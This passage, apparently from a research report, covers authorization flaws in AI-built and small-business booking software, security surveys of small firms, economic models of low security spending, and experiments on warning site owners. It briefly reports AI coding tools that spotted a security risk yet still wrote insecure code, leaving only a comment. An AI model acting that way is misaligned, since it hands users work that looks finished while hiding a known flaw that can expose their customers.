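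Supabase made a more basic change on 30 October 2026, when it stopped opening new database tables to requests from the web by default, according to Abbi Labs. This should prevent many accidental exposures, but existing tables keep their current access. Crissy Field's data end in September, too early to show any effect. Lovable also protected new projects first when it fixed an access flaw in its own service. Glitchwire's *Lovable dev fixed a critical bug for new projects* (2026) reports that older projects remained exposed, along with their owners' conversations with the AI, which sometimes contained passwords. The 48 days in the title of The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* are the time between a researcher's report to Lovable and the public disclosure.

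The best evidence on defaults comes from an experiment by Deng and colleagues. For 70 of the flaws, they restored the project to its state before the flaw appeared and had an AI tool redo the same job three times under each of eight conditions. With ordinary settings and a short request, the flaw came back in 25.7% of runs. This fell to 11.9% when they built security instructions into the tool. Telling the tool that the code had to be ready for production worked about as well (11.0%).

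Detailed technical instructions raised the rate to 45.7%, apparently because the tool followed them too literally. A weaker model brought the flaws back in 39.5% of runs, but a stronger one did no better than the standard model.

A platform could apparently halve the rate at which flaws return by adding instructions that its customers never see. The percentages don't apply to ordinary use, because all 70 jobs had already produced a flaw once. Warnings alone would achieve less, because in about a fifth of the runs where the flaw returned, the tool had identified the risk and still produced the insecure code, often with a comment or recommendation instead of a fix.

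### Booking, salon, clinic and restaurant software

The scans sort apps by the tool or database behind them, not by the owner's trade, so they give no flaw rate for booking, salon, clinic or restaurant software. Escape left out sites it could identify as health-related or educational, for legal and ethical reasons. Deng and colleagues mention a single case in which a healthcare provider's platform exposed a large volume of customer information through broken access control. Gruber, Höfig and Golla (2022) studied the apps that child-care providers use to manage their work and found flaws that outsiders could exploit to get at personal data.

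The scans are also poorly suited to finding flaws like the gym's, which logged-in members could exploit, because most of them checked only what is visible without logging in. Finding such flaws requires the source code or a test with logged-in accounts. Vendors have the code and can set up test accounts, but they rarely publish their results.

### More untrained publishers, cheaper checks

A reader told Schneier about a family friend who wanted his own holiday-rental site to avoid the big rental operators' fees. The reader expected AI to increase the rate of authorization flaws just as agents start to find them. If the friend succeeds, his guests' details will move from a company that presumably has security staff to a site that has none, which matters far more to those guests than how his site compares with the average AI-built app.

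Many people are now in the friend's position. Deng and colleagues write that Lovable reported more than eight million users and over 100,000 new applications a day in early 2026. Most of these projects may never go live, but those that do often reach the public without an outside check. Even Apple's review of new apps apparently doesn't cover the databases behind them, according to heise online's *Millionfold data leaks at AI apps*.

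AI has made checking much faster. The audit of 200 apps took 128 hours of computing time, or less than 40 minutes per app. Lovable's scan now uses language models to look for problems and can repair them automatically, according to *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025). AI tools can also find flaws in professional code. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-AM0R21ZY · supabase/supabase* describes how its model Claude found a privacy restriction in Supabase's own software that the browser enforced but the server did not. Supabase has since fixed the flaw.

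Invicti's *Security issues in vibe-coded web applications* (2025) analysed more than 20,000 apps generated with AI for the study. It found that AI-written code had become more secure since its early days, although several weaknesses were still very common.

Cheap checks are of limited use to an owner who can't judge the results. The AI auditors in the 200-app study produced 11,150 reports, which contained 2,125 distinct candidate flaws, and further checks rejected 44% of those. A small vendor with one competent developer could work through such a list for its own product. The holiday-home owner probably couldn't, and would have to rely on automatic repairs or on a platform that blocks an app's publication until the serious problems are fixed.

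The share of new apps with serious flaws may well fall as these checks spread, but the number of flawed apps could still rise. If better defaults halve the rate while the number of live apps triples, there will be 50% more flawed apps than before. The older ones will keep their flaws until somebody fixes them.

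## What surveys show about security in small businesses

Most small businesses have basic protections such as antivirus software, but few look into the security of the software they rent. In surveys, many owners also say they think they are too small to be attacked, or that they could not stop an attack. These answers help explain why a gym, for example, might have no plan for a cyber attack. Researchers have asked much less about flaws in vendors' code, so the results don't explain why the gym's booking system might lack a permission check.

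### Practices by size of firm

The most reliable figures come from the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), an official study by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the Home Office. Researchers questioned 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025, mostly by telephone. They picked the businesses at random, so the results should represent British firms better than a poll of volunteers would. However, the survey leaves out sole traders, such as a personal trainer who works alone, so it misses some of the smallest businesses.

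DSIT calls firms with one to nine employees "micro" and those with 250 or more "large". In the table below, "multifactor authentication" means a login that needs a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone.

| Experience or practice | Micro firms | Large firms |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a breach or attack in the past year | 42% | 69% |
| Reviewed the security risks of immediate suppliers | 12% | 48% |
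| Had a formal incident response plan | 21% | 76% |
| Gave staff security training | 14% | 84% |
| Required multifactor authentication | 43% | 90% |
| Had an outside security provider | 44% | 42% |

The margin of error is about three percentage points for micro firms and up to 8.5 for large ones. Every row except the last shows a clear difference.

DSIT's figures in the first row include failed attacks, so they do not show that large firms are easier to break into. Of the affected firms, 88% had encountered phishing, in which attackers use fraudulent emails or websites to try to trick staff. A company with 300 inboxes will receive more phishing emails than one with three. It is also more likely to have software that counts them, and one large business told interviewers that it blocks over 1,000 a week. DSIT suggests that small firms may be worse at noticing attacks. Only 1% of all businesses,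 and 3% of large ones, said that outsiders had gained access to their files or networks.

In micro firms, the owner, the chief executive or another senior manager was usually in charge of security. Only 3% of these firms had someone in an IT role doing it.

Security practices seem to have worsened at small firms, which DSIT defines as those with 10 to 49 employees. The share that carried out a security risk assessment fell from 48% to 41% in a year, and the share with a formal security policy fell from 59% to 52%. But the figure for risk assessments was also 41% the year before it reached 48%, so the 48% may have been the exception. Micro firms, which are about five times as numerous, improved on some measures, and their use of multifactor authentication rose from 35% to 43%.

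### What a breach costs the business

DSIT asked firms that had identified a breach or attack to estimate the total cost of the most disruptive one, including staff time and longer-term costs. The median estimate was £0. About one in 20 of the micro and small firms in this group put the cost at £4,000 or more.

The median cost is so low because only 19% of affected businesses suffered a material outcome, such as losing money, data or access to their files. Among the micro and small firms that did, the median cost was £560 and the 95th percentile was £14,440, although these figures come from just 122 firms.

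Australian officials quote a much higher figure. A government minister wrote in SmartCompany (2024) that the average cyber incident cost a small business A$46,000 in the 2022–23 financial year. This average covers only crimes that victims reported to the government, and people are presumably more likely to report costly ones. A few very large losses also raise an average without changing the median, which is one reason DSIT has stopped publishing averages. Both figures can therefore be right, but the British one is a better guide to what a typical owner has experienced, while the Australian one gives a better idea of how large losses can be.

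DSIT describes its costs as "perceived" because many firms don't keep track of them. The figures also exclude costs to customers. If a British gym had lost a waitlist entry the way the Melbourne gym apparently did, it would probably have reported a cost of £0, if it had noticed the error. The member would have borne the loss instead of the gym, and economic models of low security spending include this kind of mismatch.

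### Too small to attack, or too small to defend

auDA, the organization that manages Australia's .au internet addresses, surveyed 408 small-business owners and managers in February and March 2026 for its report *Digital Lives of Australians 2026* (2026). Of these, 38% agreed that criminals would not target their business because it was too small, and 47% agreed that they can't protect their business if big, well-resourced companies can't protect themselves.

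Just over half of the owners who thought they were too small to be a target also felt powerless to stop an attack. These views are compatible, since the first is about how likely an attack is and the second is about whether the owner could stop it. Either view can lead an owner to do nothing. The owner of a cleaning business asked, "What chance do we have when big companies are getting hacked?"

Owners who thought they were too small to be a target were less likely to use multifactor authentication where it was available (38%, compared with 57% of other owners). The groups contained roughly 155 and 250 people, so sampling error alone could put the 19-point gap off by about 10 points in either direction. The gap is probably real, at least among people like those surveyed.

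According to auDA, the belief encourages complacency. It may, but the survey can't show that it does. Half of the respondents were sole traders, who may be more likely to see themselves as too small and may also have fewer accounts worth protecting. The respondents came from an opt-in market research panel, so they are less representative than DSIT's random sample.

Many owners in auDA's discussion groups did not know that criminals often use automated tools to attack thousands of businesses at once, whatever their size. Being small offers even less protection against incidental exploitation, because nobody has to consider the business a worthwhile target. For example, an agent that books a gym class goes to that gym because its user is a member there.

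### Cost and time

Owners also say security costs too much and they don't have time for it. Among the firms in auDA's survey that wanted regular security training for staff but did not provide it, 51% blamed the cost and 39% a lack of time. Among those that wanted up-to-date antivirus software but didn't have it, 47% blamed the cost and 22% a lack of time.

These percentages leave out owners who weren't interested. When DSIT asked British businesses why they had no cyber insurance, only 19% said it was too expensive. More said they had not heard of it (39%), that it wasn't a budget priority (34%) or that their leaders weren't interested (27%). Price may matter most to owners who have already decided they want protection.

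Among the Australian firms that knew what they spent on security, the median was A$500 a year, ranging from A$200 for sole traders to A$5,000 for the largest firms in the survey. More than a third of all the firms surveyed did not know what they spent.

Cost can't explain every security step that firms skip, because some firms already have the tools and need only some staff time to use them properly. The *2026 Small Business Cybersecurity Awareness & Practices Survey* (2026) covers 1,000 leaders of American businesses. The National Cybersecurity Alliance, a nonprofit, produced it with the US government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). SecureWorld's *Survey Reveals the Top Cybersecurity Risks, Challenges for SMBs* (2026) reports that 88.4% of the businesses surveyed had backups but only 61.4% had tested them, and that 86.8% used multifactor authentication but only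 51.1% required it on all key accounts.

The American firms look far better protected than the British ones, but the American survey included companies with up to 1,000 employees. It found that 86.8% of firms used multifactor authentication, close to the 90% that DSIT found among large British firms.

Owners may also struggle to tell which measures are worth having. In *Revealing Barriers to Cyber-Protection Among Small and Medium Businesses*, a study from Washington University in St. Louis, Bokobza, Chang and colleagues (2024) warn that owners may judge a defence by whether it seems good value rather than by how well it works. They cite an Israeli survey in which 22% of small and medium businesses knew of the national cyber agency's recommendations.

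Better publicity would probably help only some small businesses. In Britain, 58% of businesses recognised at least one government campaign or piece of guidance when DSIT named it. Of these, 38% had changed something as a result and 46% had done nothing.

### Whether owners learn from an incident

One of the owners auDA interviewed, whom it calls Terry, runs two businesses in New South Wales. The larger one, which has 30 employees, lost a month of data after hackers got in. It now has security policies, insurance, monitoring software and regular training. The smaller business has no formal policies, insurance or training, because Terry thinks its size makes it less of a target and its revenue doesn't justify the expense. He clearly knows about the risk, so he would learn little from an awareness campaign.

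In the American survey, 74.9% of the businesses that had suffered a breach had a response plan that they followed, compared with 51.5% of the others. SecureWorld concludes that most organizations prepare only after something has gone wrong. The difference could also arise because firms that watch their systems closely are more likely to discover a breach.

For *Exploring the economic role of cybersecurity in SMEs*, Arroyabe, Arranz and colleagues surveyed 239 small and medium British firms online in 2022. They found no evidence that past incidents, or the damage they caused, led firms to adopt more security measures, though a sample this small could miss a modest effect.

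DSIT's figures fall in between. After their most disruptive breach or attack, 58% of micro firms and 84% of large ones took some step to prevent another. Even among businesses that had suffered a material loss, 14% did nothing.

### Software that owners can't inspect

A gym could follow all the usual advice and still have the flaw that made the stranger lose a place in the class. Multifactor authentication and antivirus software would not have helped, because the vendor's server was missing the necessary check. The British government's Cyber Essentials certificate requires firewalls, secure settings, control of user accounts, malware protection and prompt updates. These are sensible precautions, but the certificate doesn't show whether a rented booking system checks who owns a reservation.

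The owner's main chance to influence this comes when choosing the software. DSIT asked businesses how much security matters when they buy it:

| Answer | Share of businesses |
|---|---|
| To a large extent | 22% |
| To some extent, but not a major concern | 20% |
| Not a major concern, because they buy from established companies | 38% |
| Not at all | 12% |
| Don't know | 7% |

Among large firms, 69% chose the first answer.

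An owner who can't judge code can reasonably buy from an established company, because a big vendor can more easily afford testing. But this doesn't guarantee that the software is secure, since the gym's vendor was apparently a major one.

Some buyers notice a weakness and accept it. A manager at a medium-sized wholesale or retail business told DSIT's interviewers that the company had adopted a new customer-records system that did not support multifactor authentication, even though the manager had pointed this out beforehand. The interview doesn't include the company's reason, though price, features or a lack of alternatives could outweigh a security concern.

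Reviewing suppliers' risks is the most relevant practice in the survey, but only 12% of micro firms do this, and a review might not uncover a missing permission check. The larger businesses that DSIT interviewed said they ask suppliers for certificates, send them questionnaires and check how they store sensitive data. A vendor could give good answers to all of this without knowing that its server was missing a permission check. The 48% of large firms that review their suppliers may therefore be only slightly better protected against this type of flaw.

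Hiring a security provider has similar limits, because providers usually look after a client's devices, accounts and network and can't normally read another vendor's code. According to SmartCompany, research for Cyber Wardens, an Australian training programme, found that many small businesses that feel safe leave security to outside providers and become passive about it. This is risky if the owner never asks what the provider covers.

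These surveys contain little about the vendors' own practices, which would be more informative. DSIT's sample included 81 businesses in information and communication, a sector that includes software companies. They were about twice as likely as the average business to have an incident response plan (49%, compared with 25%), but having a plan doesn't show whether their products check permissions. DSIT also found that 22% of businesses had heard of the government's Software Security Code of Practice, a voluntary code for companies that develop or sell software, but it doesn't report how many vendors follow the code.

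### Breaches that nobody notices

In its technical report, DSIT warns that businesses can report only the breaches they have detected. It adds that some may give answers that make them look good, and that those with the most serious incidents may be less willing to take part. Some respondents also did not know basic facts. DSIT spoke to the person most responsible for security in each firm, yet 22% of the businesses did not know whether they had cyber insurance. In the American survey, 5.6% of leaders did not know whether they had suffered a breach.

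The totals also depend on what people count. In auDA's survey, 13% of small businesses said they had experienced a cyber attack, far below the 42% of British micro firms and the 50.5% of American businesses that reported an incident. Australian businesses are probably not that much safer. The British figure, from DSIT, includes unsuccessful phishing emails, which an Australian owner might not think of as an attack, and the American figure includes suspected incidents.

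Misuse of an authorization flaw is especially likely to go unreported because it looks like normal customer activity, and the records that could reveal it are usually on the vendor's server. A gym might learn of it only when a member complained about a missing booking, and staff could easily assume that was a mistake. The share of British businesses that reported access by outsiders, 1%, is therefore a poor guide to how often customers or their agents access records they shouldn't.

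DSIT includes accidental breaches in its general count but tries to exclude from its cyber crime figures any breach in which nobody deliberately targeted the organization. If incidental exploitation by agents became common, most of it would be missing from the crime figures even if every business noticed and reported it.

### Australia's parliamentary inquiry

In early June 2026, Australia's House of Representatives set up a committee on the cyber security of small and medium-sized organizations. Burke (2026), the minister responsible for cyber security, welcomed it in a speech, *Launch of Horizon 2 of the Cyber Security Strategy*. On 7 July, about a month before the ABC published the gym story, Pollock (2026) reported in *Govt opens inquiry into cyber security preparedness of SMBs* that the committee had begun work.

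The committee has been running its own survey of business owners, according to the news article *Cyber inquiry seeks SME feedback on risk, defences*. The survey covers owners' experience of incidents, the cost of security and how easily they can get advice. The chair, Sally Sitou, said that small businesses too often have to defend themselves without the time, tools or resources they need.

The terms of reference, which appear in auDA's submission, cover the state of small organizations' security, government guidance, standards for these organizations, access to security services, staff training and the effect of security on winning work from government and large companies. None covers the duties of companies that write the software, although the final item allows for "any other related matters".

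In its submission, auDA recommended free guidance, simple incident plans, cheap training and telling owners that they are not too small to be targets. It also said that small businesses "should not be expected to become cyber security experts". In a submission summarised in AICD (2026), the Australian Institute of Company Directors backed a government plan for a central source of guidance called the CyberSmart Hub. Such measures could reduce phishing losses and weak passwords, but not flaws in vendors' code.

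The SMSF Association (2026), which represents professionals who work with self-managed pension funds, told the committee that small accounting and advice practices increasingly rely on cloud software, third-party applications and outside providers. The committee does not appear to have published its findings yet.

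## Economic explanations of low security spending

Some businesses spend little on security because they misjudge the risk. Others judge it correctly but have little reason to spend more, because most of the harm from a breach would fall on their customers. Economists have studied the second group more closely. They have also asked why customers don't reward secure software and why protection costs small firms more.

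### How much a firm should spend

The standard model comes from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. A firm holds some information, such as a list of customers. The model uses four quantities:

- v is the chance that an attempt to breach the information succeeds if the firm spends nothing extra on security.
- L is the firm's loss from a breach, multiplied by the chance that anybody attempts one.
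- z is the extra amount the firm spends on security.
- S(z,v) is the chance that an attempt succeeds after the firm has spent z.

Without extra spending, the firm's expected loss is vL. Gordon and Loeb look for the spending that brings the firm the largest net benefit. This is the same as minimizing its total cost, as *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a later guide to the model, points out:

S(z,v)L + z

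Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra pound spent on security reduces the risk by less than the one before. A firm should therefore stop spending when the next pound would reduce its expected losses by less than a pound. If that is true of even the first pound, the firm should spend nothing.

The answer depends on how quickly spending reduces the risk, and Gordon and Loeb worked it out for two families of function:

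S = v/(αz + 1)^β and S = v^(αz + 1)

Here α and β measure how much protection the money buys. In both families, the best spending is always below vL/e, which is about 37% of the firm's expected loss, and it is often much lower.

In the second family, very vulnerable information costs too much to protect, so the firm should spend nothing on it. In one of Gordon and Loeb's examples, with a potential loss of $400,000, spending is worthwhile only if vulnerability (v) is between about 0.1 and 0.7. A cleaning-business owner in auDA's study argued similarly that small firms have no chance when big companies get hacked.

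Gordon and Loeb left open whether the 37% limit held for every function that meets their assumptions. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* shows that it doesn't, giving a function that meets all the assumptions and makes it worth spending up to 50% of the expected loss. If one technical condition is relaxed, the figure can come close to 100%. Willemson also cites earlier counterexamples, which departed further from the original model.

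Willemson used functions in which spending enough removes the risk completely. A missing permission check is similar, because a developer who knows where it is can eliminate the flaw at a roughly fixed cost. If the flaw carries an expected loss of £800 and the repair costs £700, the firm should pay for the repair, even though that is 88% of the expected loss.

Willemson saw no reason to assume that any function in Gordon and Loeb's two families describes real security spending. Gordon told Smith Brain Trust (2022), a publication of the University of Maryland's business school, that the US Better Business Bureau had recommended the model to small businesses. An owner who treated the model's 37% limit as a rule might turn down a repair that was well worth the money.

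### Losses that fall on customers

The model is more useful for showing how the best amount changes when a firm counts other people's losses. Take the first family with β = 1, so that S = v/(αz + 1). The best spending is then:

z = (√(αvL) − 1)/α

or zero if αvL is 1 or less. Suppose that v is 0.2 and α is 0.001 per pound, so the first £1,000 of spending halves the chance of a breach. A breach would cost the firm £4,000 and its customers another £16,000. All these inputs are invented for illustration.

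| | Counting only the firm's loss | Counting customers' losses too |
|---|---|---|
| Potential loss (L) | £4,000 | £20,000 |
| Expected loss with no spending | £800 | £4,000 |
| αvL | 0.8 | 4 |
| Best spending | £0 | £1,000 |
| Chance of a breach at that spending | 20% | 10% |

If the firm spent the £1,000, its own expected loss would fall by £400 and its customers' by £1,600. Together they would gain £1,000, but the firm would be £600 worse off, so it has no financial reason to spend the money unless somebody makes it pay for its customers' losses or shares the cost. The customers' £16,000 is an externality. Gordon, Loeb and colleagues extended their model in 2015 to include externalities, and for the same two families the 37% limit applies to everybody's combined expected loss.

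An externality doesn't always justify more spending. With these inputs, spending on security is worthwhile only if the combined loss exceeds £5,000. If a lost place in a gym class is worth £20, fifty lost places would add £1,000 to the firm's £4,000 loss, and the best spending would still be zero. The combined loss could easily exceed £5,000 if the software also exposed medical details or home addresses.

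The best evidence that firms take more care when they bear the loss comes from cash machine fraud. Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* describes a survey of this fraud in several countries. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud, while American banks had much less fraud.

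Banks in these countries differed in other ways too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the rule. But it shows how firms actually behaved, while much of the other support for the externality argument is hypothetical. For example, Anderson repeats the economist Hal Varian's plausible conjecture that people might pay $100 to protect their own computers but wouldn't pay even $1 to stop those computers being used to attack Amazon.

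The American banks also spent less on security than the European ones, but they had a reason to spend the money where it reduced fraud. A low security budget is therefore weak evidence of poor security.

### Software that buyers can't judge

Vendors would have a reason to spend more on security if customers paid extra for secure software, but customers can do this only if they can tell which software is secure. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) showed that when buyers know less about quality than sellers do, low-quality goods can drive better ones out of the market.

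In Anderson's version of the argument, 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each are for sale alongside 100 bad ones, or "lemons", worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which is which. Buyers who think they have an even chance of getting a good car will pay $2,000, but nobody will sell a good car at that price. Once buyers notice that only lemons are on offer, the price falls to $1,000.

Anderson thinks the same thing happens with security products. A booking-software vendor that tests its permission checks thoroughly has to recover the cost, while a rival that skips the tests can charge less. If gym owners can't tell the difference, they have no reason to pay the higher price.

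Many businesses in DSIT's survey relied on a vendor's reputation instead. But Anderson notes that managers sometimes buy from big names even when they know the product is inferior, because nobody will blame them if something goes wrong.

Certificates can have a similar problem. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, the vendor pays the evaluator and can look for the most lenient one. Anderson was involved in about half a dozen disputes over such evaluations and found the scheme unsatisfactory in all of them. Disputed cases are likely to be the worst ones, so they are weak evidence about the average certificate. *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007) quotes a passage from their later survey of the economics of security, which says that some schemes are so badly run that approved products are less secure than products chosen at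 random.

The blog post *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) disputes the comparison with used cars, arguing that sellers of security are as ill-informed as buyers. It cites a Forrester survey in which nearly every company rated its security controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of their incidents varied widely. The survey supports the claim that companies can't judge their own protection, but it doesn't show what sellers know, because the companies were using security controls rather than selling them.

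The objection fits parts of the long tail well. The man building his own holiday-rental site with AI probably doesn't know whether its permission checks work, and the gym's vendor may not have known about its flaw either. Vendors can at least find out by testing their own software, but they have little reason to if customers won't pay more for a tested product. Vendors may therefore be unaware of flaws partly because buyers can't tell which products are secure.

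The two accounts lead to different remedies. A trustworthy label would let buyers choose the better products if vendors already know which ones are secure, but if vendors don't know, somebody has to test the software first. Neither account includes sales figures showing that secure booking software loses customers to insecure rivals, so the size of the effect is unknown.

### Protection that depends on other firms

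A firm may also spend less on security because its own precautions won't protect it from other firms' carelessness. Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, began with the example of airlines, which can screen the bags they check in but may receive a bomb in a bag transferred from another airline.

In their two-firm example, a disaster costs a firm 1,000. A firm that doesn't invest in security has a 20% chance of causing its own disaster, and it can remove that risk for 185. It also has a 10% chance of passing a disaster on to the other firm. Each firm's total expected cost depends on what both of them do:

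| | Other firm invests | Other firm doesn't invest |
|---|---|---|
| Firm invests | 185 | 285 |
| Firm doesn't invest | 200 | 280 |

If the other firm invests, the first firm should too, because investing would cost it 185 and not investing would cost it 200. If the other firm doesn't invest, investing isn't worthwhile, because the first firm might suffer a disaster anyway. Both firms can therefore end up paying 280 each, even though each would pay only 185 if both invested. Neither would save money by investing alone.

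The problem can be worse on a computer network, where one infected machine may infect all the others. With the same numbers, Kunreuther and Heal's network formula gives a gain of about 77 for one of ten unprotected firms that invests in security, compared with 200 for a firm on its own. As the number of unprotected machines grows, the gain approaches zero.

Security failures do spread in this way. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) describes the 2017 WannaCry attack, which spread from machine to machine two months after Microsoft had released a patch and caused more than $4 billion in losses. But Kunreuther and Heal's argument is theoretical, and the attack doesn't show that firms delayed patching because they expected others to delay too. Slow procedures or neglect could explain the delay just as well.

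The gym case fits the model only partly. A faulty cancellation check at one gym doesn't infect another, so the owners aren't waiting for one another to act. But each gym depends on its vendor to repair flaws. Murphy and Stone give a similar example from 2014, when a flaw called Heartbleed affected widely used encryption software. The fix was simple, but customers whose products contained that software had to wait for the product's maker to update them. This took weeks, or never happened if the maker had gone out of business.

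### Fixed costs and the security poverty line

Gordon and Loeb assume that a firm already has some security in place and can add to it a little at a time. A small firm may have to pay a large sum before it gets any benefit, for instance to have a consultant find out what is wrong. In the worked example, the best level of spending leaves the firm and its customers £1,000 better off in total. If a consultant charged £1,200 before any work could start, doing nothing would be cheaper, even counting the customers' losses.

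A vendor can spread such costs. Suppose 50 gyms like the one in the example rent the same software, and each pound spent on the shared code reduces the risk at every gym as much as a pound spent by a single gym reduced its own. Gordon and Loeb did not model spending that protects several firms at once, but applying their formula to this case gives a best total of about £13,100, or £263 per gym. The chance of a breach at each gym would fall from 20% to 1.4%, whereas a gym acting alone would spend £1,000 and still face a 10% chance. Sharing the consultant's fee would add only £24 per gym.

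This makes it cheapest for the vendor to provide protection, even if the real savings are much smaller than in the example. But the vendor loses money from a flaw only if its customers find out and leave, or if somebody makes it pay. The externality and the buyers' inability to judge software therefore both weaken the vendor's incentive to spend on security.

Wendy Nather, a security analyst, coined the term "security poverty line" in 2011 for the level below which organizations can't afford effective security. In *The Security Poverty Line, and junk food* (2011), Nather rejects the idea that such organizations simply don't care. Their one IT person, if they have one, is too busy fixing problems to maintain security. They depend heavily on outside suppliers and often leave decisions about risk to those suppliers. Nather found that $2,000 would buy mostly older, less effective tools, including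 scanners that list problems the owner can't afford to fix.

*Buying down risk* (Herr, Morgus and colleagues, 2022) describes a shortage of expertise, capability and influence as well as money. Influence matters especially to a gym that wants its vendor to fix something, because one small customer has little bargaining power.

Cost may explain some of the gaps between micro and large firms in DSIT's survey, but it doesn't explain every precaution that small firms skip. The smallest firms aren't necessarily the worst off. *All Those Companies that Can't Afford Dedicated Security*, a post on Schneier's blog, quotes an argument that the problem is typical of companies with a few hundred to a few thousand employees, which hold data worth stealing but have no dedicated security staff.

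Some of Nather's prices are out of date now that AI tools can audit a small app's code quickly. Murphy and Stone expect code-review tools to keep getting cheaper, but they think struggling organizations will adopt them slowly because each organization has to fit the tools into its own systems.

### Underinvestment for whom

The US Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) says that externalities may lead to "rational underinvestment" in security. A firm's spending can be rational for the firm itself but too low when other people's interests are also counted. In the worked example, the firm's rational choice is to spend nothing, which is £1,000 too little for the firm and its customers taken together.

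A firm can also spend less on security than its own interests justify. If v is really 0.5 but the owner believes it is 0.2, the owner will spend nothing, although the best spending for the firm alone is £414. Better information would help this owner, but it wouldn't change the decision of an owner who already had the numbers right and whose customers would bear most of the loss.

There is a serious case that many small firms spend roughly the right amount on security. Murphy and Stone, who want firms to spend more, concede that low spending has mostly worked. Until recently, attacks took skilled human labour and vulnerable companies far outnumbered capable attackers, so most firms escaped notice. DSIT's median cost of £0, even for a firm's most disruptive breach, also supports this case.

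Owners expect larger losses when surveys ask them to imagine a serious incident. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) cites a survey by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in which 57% of small and medium firms thought such an incident could probably put them out of business. Both findings can be true if most breaches cost little and a few are ruinous. Gordon and Loeb's model fits the ruinous breaches badly because it assumes that owners care only about the average loss. Owners who fear losing the whole business should spend more than the model suggests.

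Murphy and Stone also consider whether a firm could wait to spend on security until attackers take an interest in it. They reply that security staff may be scarce if many firms start hiring at once, and that repairs can take years. Their main example is the credit-reporting company Equifax, where an audit found serious gaps in security patching years before attackers stole records on about 148 million Americans in 2017. Both points apply more to a company with a sprawling old network than to a small vendor that needs to add a permission check. They also reply that breaches harm customers and the public. That is a good reason for governments to act, but it gives the firm no reason to spend unless it expects new rules or lawsuits.

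The case for waiting weakens as attempts become more common. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* argues that AI agents make it profitable to attack companies that once seemed too small to target. Incidental exploitation adds attempts that don't have to be profitable. In Gordon and Loeb's model, more attempts mean a larger L, so firms should spend more. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) extends the model to attacks that come in bursts, which may suit a flaw that many agents can find at about the same time.

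Firms' own responses won't necessarily close the gap. If the chance of an attempt doubles in the worked example, the best level of spending for the firm alone rises from zero to about £265. The best level when customers' losses are also counted rises from £1,000 to about £1,830. The firm would spend more, but the shortfall would grow from £1,000 to more than £1,500.

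## Field experiments in getting website owners to fix flaws

Some owners leave flaws in place because nobody has told them about the problem. Since 2011, researchers have tested how much warnings help by notifying some owners of flawed or hacked systems and comparing their repairs with those of an unwarned control group. Most warnings helped, but the gain ranged from about two percentage points to more than 40.

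The control groups matter because many problems go away by themselves. Owners update their software, restart infected devices or close old websites for reasons unrelated to any warning.

### Warnings by email

Vasek and Moore (2012), in *Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?*, studied websites that were spreading malware, using reports that people sent to StopBadware, a nonprofit, over two months in late 2011. One day after detailed notices went out, 32% of the sites that were sent one were clean, compared with 13% of sites that received no notice. After 16 days the figures were 62% and 45%. Notices that barely described the malware worked about as well as no notice.

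*You've Got Vulnerability* (Li, Durumeric and colleagues, 2016) describes a much larger experiment, covering about 310,000 machines with one of three problems. Some were industrial control systems that anyone on the internet could reach, some had gaps in their firewalls, and some were servers that attackers could use to flood other systems with traffic. The researchers either emailed the network operators directly or asked computer emergency response teams (CERTs), which coordinate responses to security problems, to pass the warning on.

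Detailed emails sent directly to the operators worked best. *Remedying Security Concerns at an Internet Scale* (Li, 2019) reports that at most 18% of these contacts fixed at least one machine within two weeks, about 11 percentage points more than without a warning. For the firewall problem, the researchers felt obliged to warn everyone, so they compared repairs with those in the weeks before the emails. Most of the extra repairs came within a few days, and a second email to contacts who had done nothing made no difference.

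None of the emails had a significant effect on the servers that could flood others. Li suggests that operators had already heard many warnings about this problem. They may also have cared less because the flood hits somebody else, which would fit the economic argument about externalities. But malware on a website mostly harms visitors rather than the owner, and Vasek and Moore's notices did get owners to remove it.

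Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues (2016), in *Hey, You Have a Problem*, divided 44,790 vulnerable websites at random into five equal groups. They kept one as a control and emailed a different contact for each of the other four: standard addresses such as webmaster@, the domain's registered owner, the hosting provider, or CERTs and similar organizations. Nearly all the sites ran WordPress with known flaws that an update would fix. After a month and two reminders, between 25% and 27% of the notified WordPress sites were no longer vulnerable, compared with 23% of those in the control group.

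The other 925 were popular sites where the researchers themselves had discovered flaws that let attackers run code in a visitor's browser. Between 9% and 17% of the notified sites fixed these flaws, compared with 2% of the control group. No update existed for them, so owners who weren't warned had little chance of fixing them.

### Reaching someone who can act

Many of the emails never reached anyone. Every message bounced for half of the WordPress sites that Stock and colleagues contacted through standard addresses. About 19% of the domains in the registered-owner group had no email address on record. In all, recipients opened only 2,064 of the 35,832 reports (5.8%). When somebody read a report, the site was fixed about 40% of the time, although some of those owners would have updated their software anyway.

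Asking an intermediary to forward the warning did not reliably work. The five hosting providers with the most vulnerable sites in their group were responsible for 2,082 of them and opened none of the reports. Of the 20 national CERTs the researchers contacted, ten replied or otherwise reacted but did not view any reports. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, asking the American CERT to pass on the warning worked no better than sending no warning.

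Google has a more reliable way to reach owners who register with its Search Console, a service that shows how a site appears in search results. Li also describes a study of 760,935 website hijackings in 2014 and 2015. When Google contacted the owner directly, more than 75% of the sites recovered, compared with 43% of those that had only a warning label in search results. The study was not randomized, and owners who register are probably more attentive than others. Google's public warnings also drive visitors away, which gives owners a strong reason to act.

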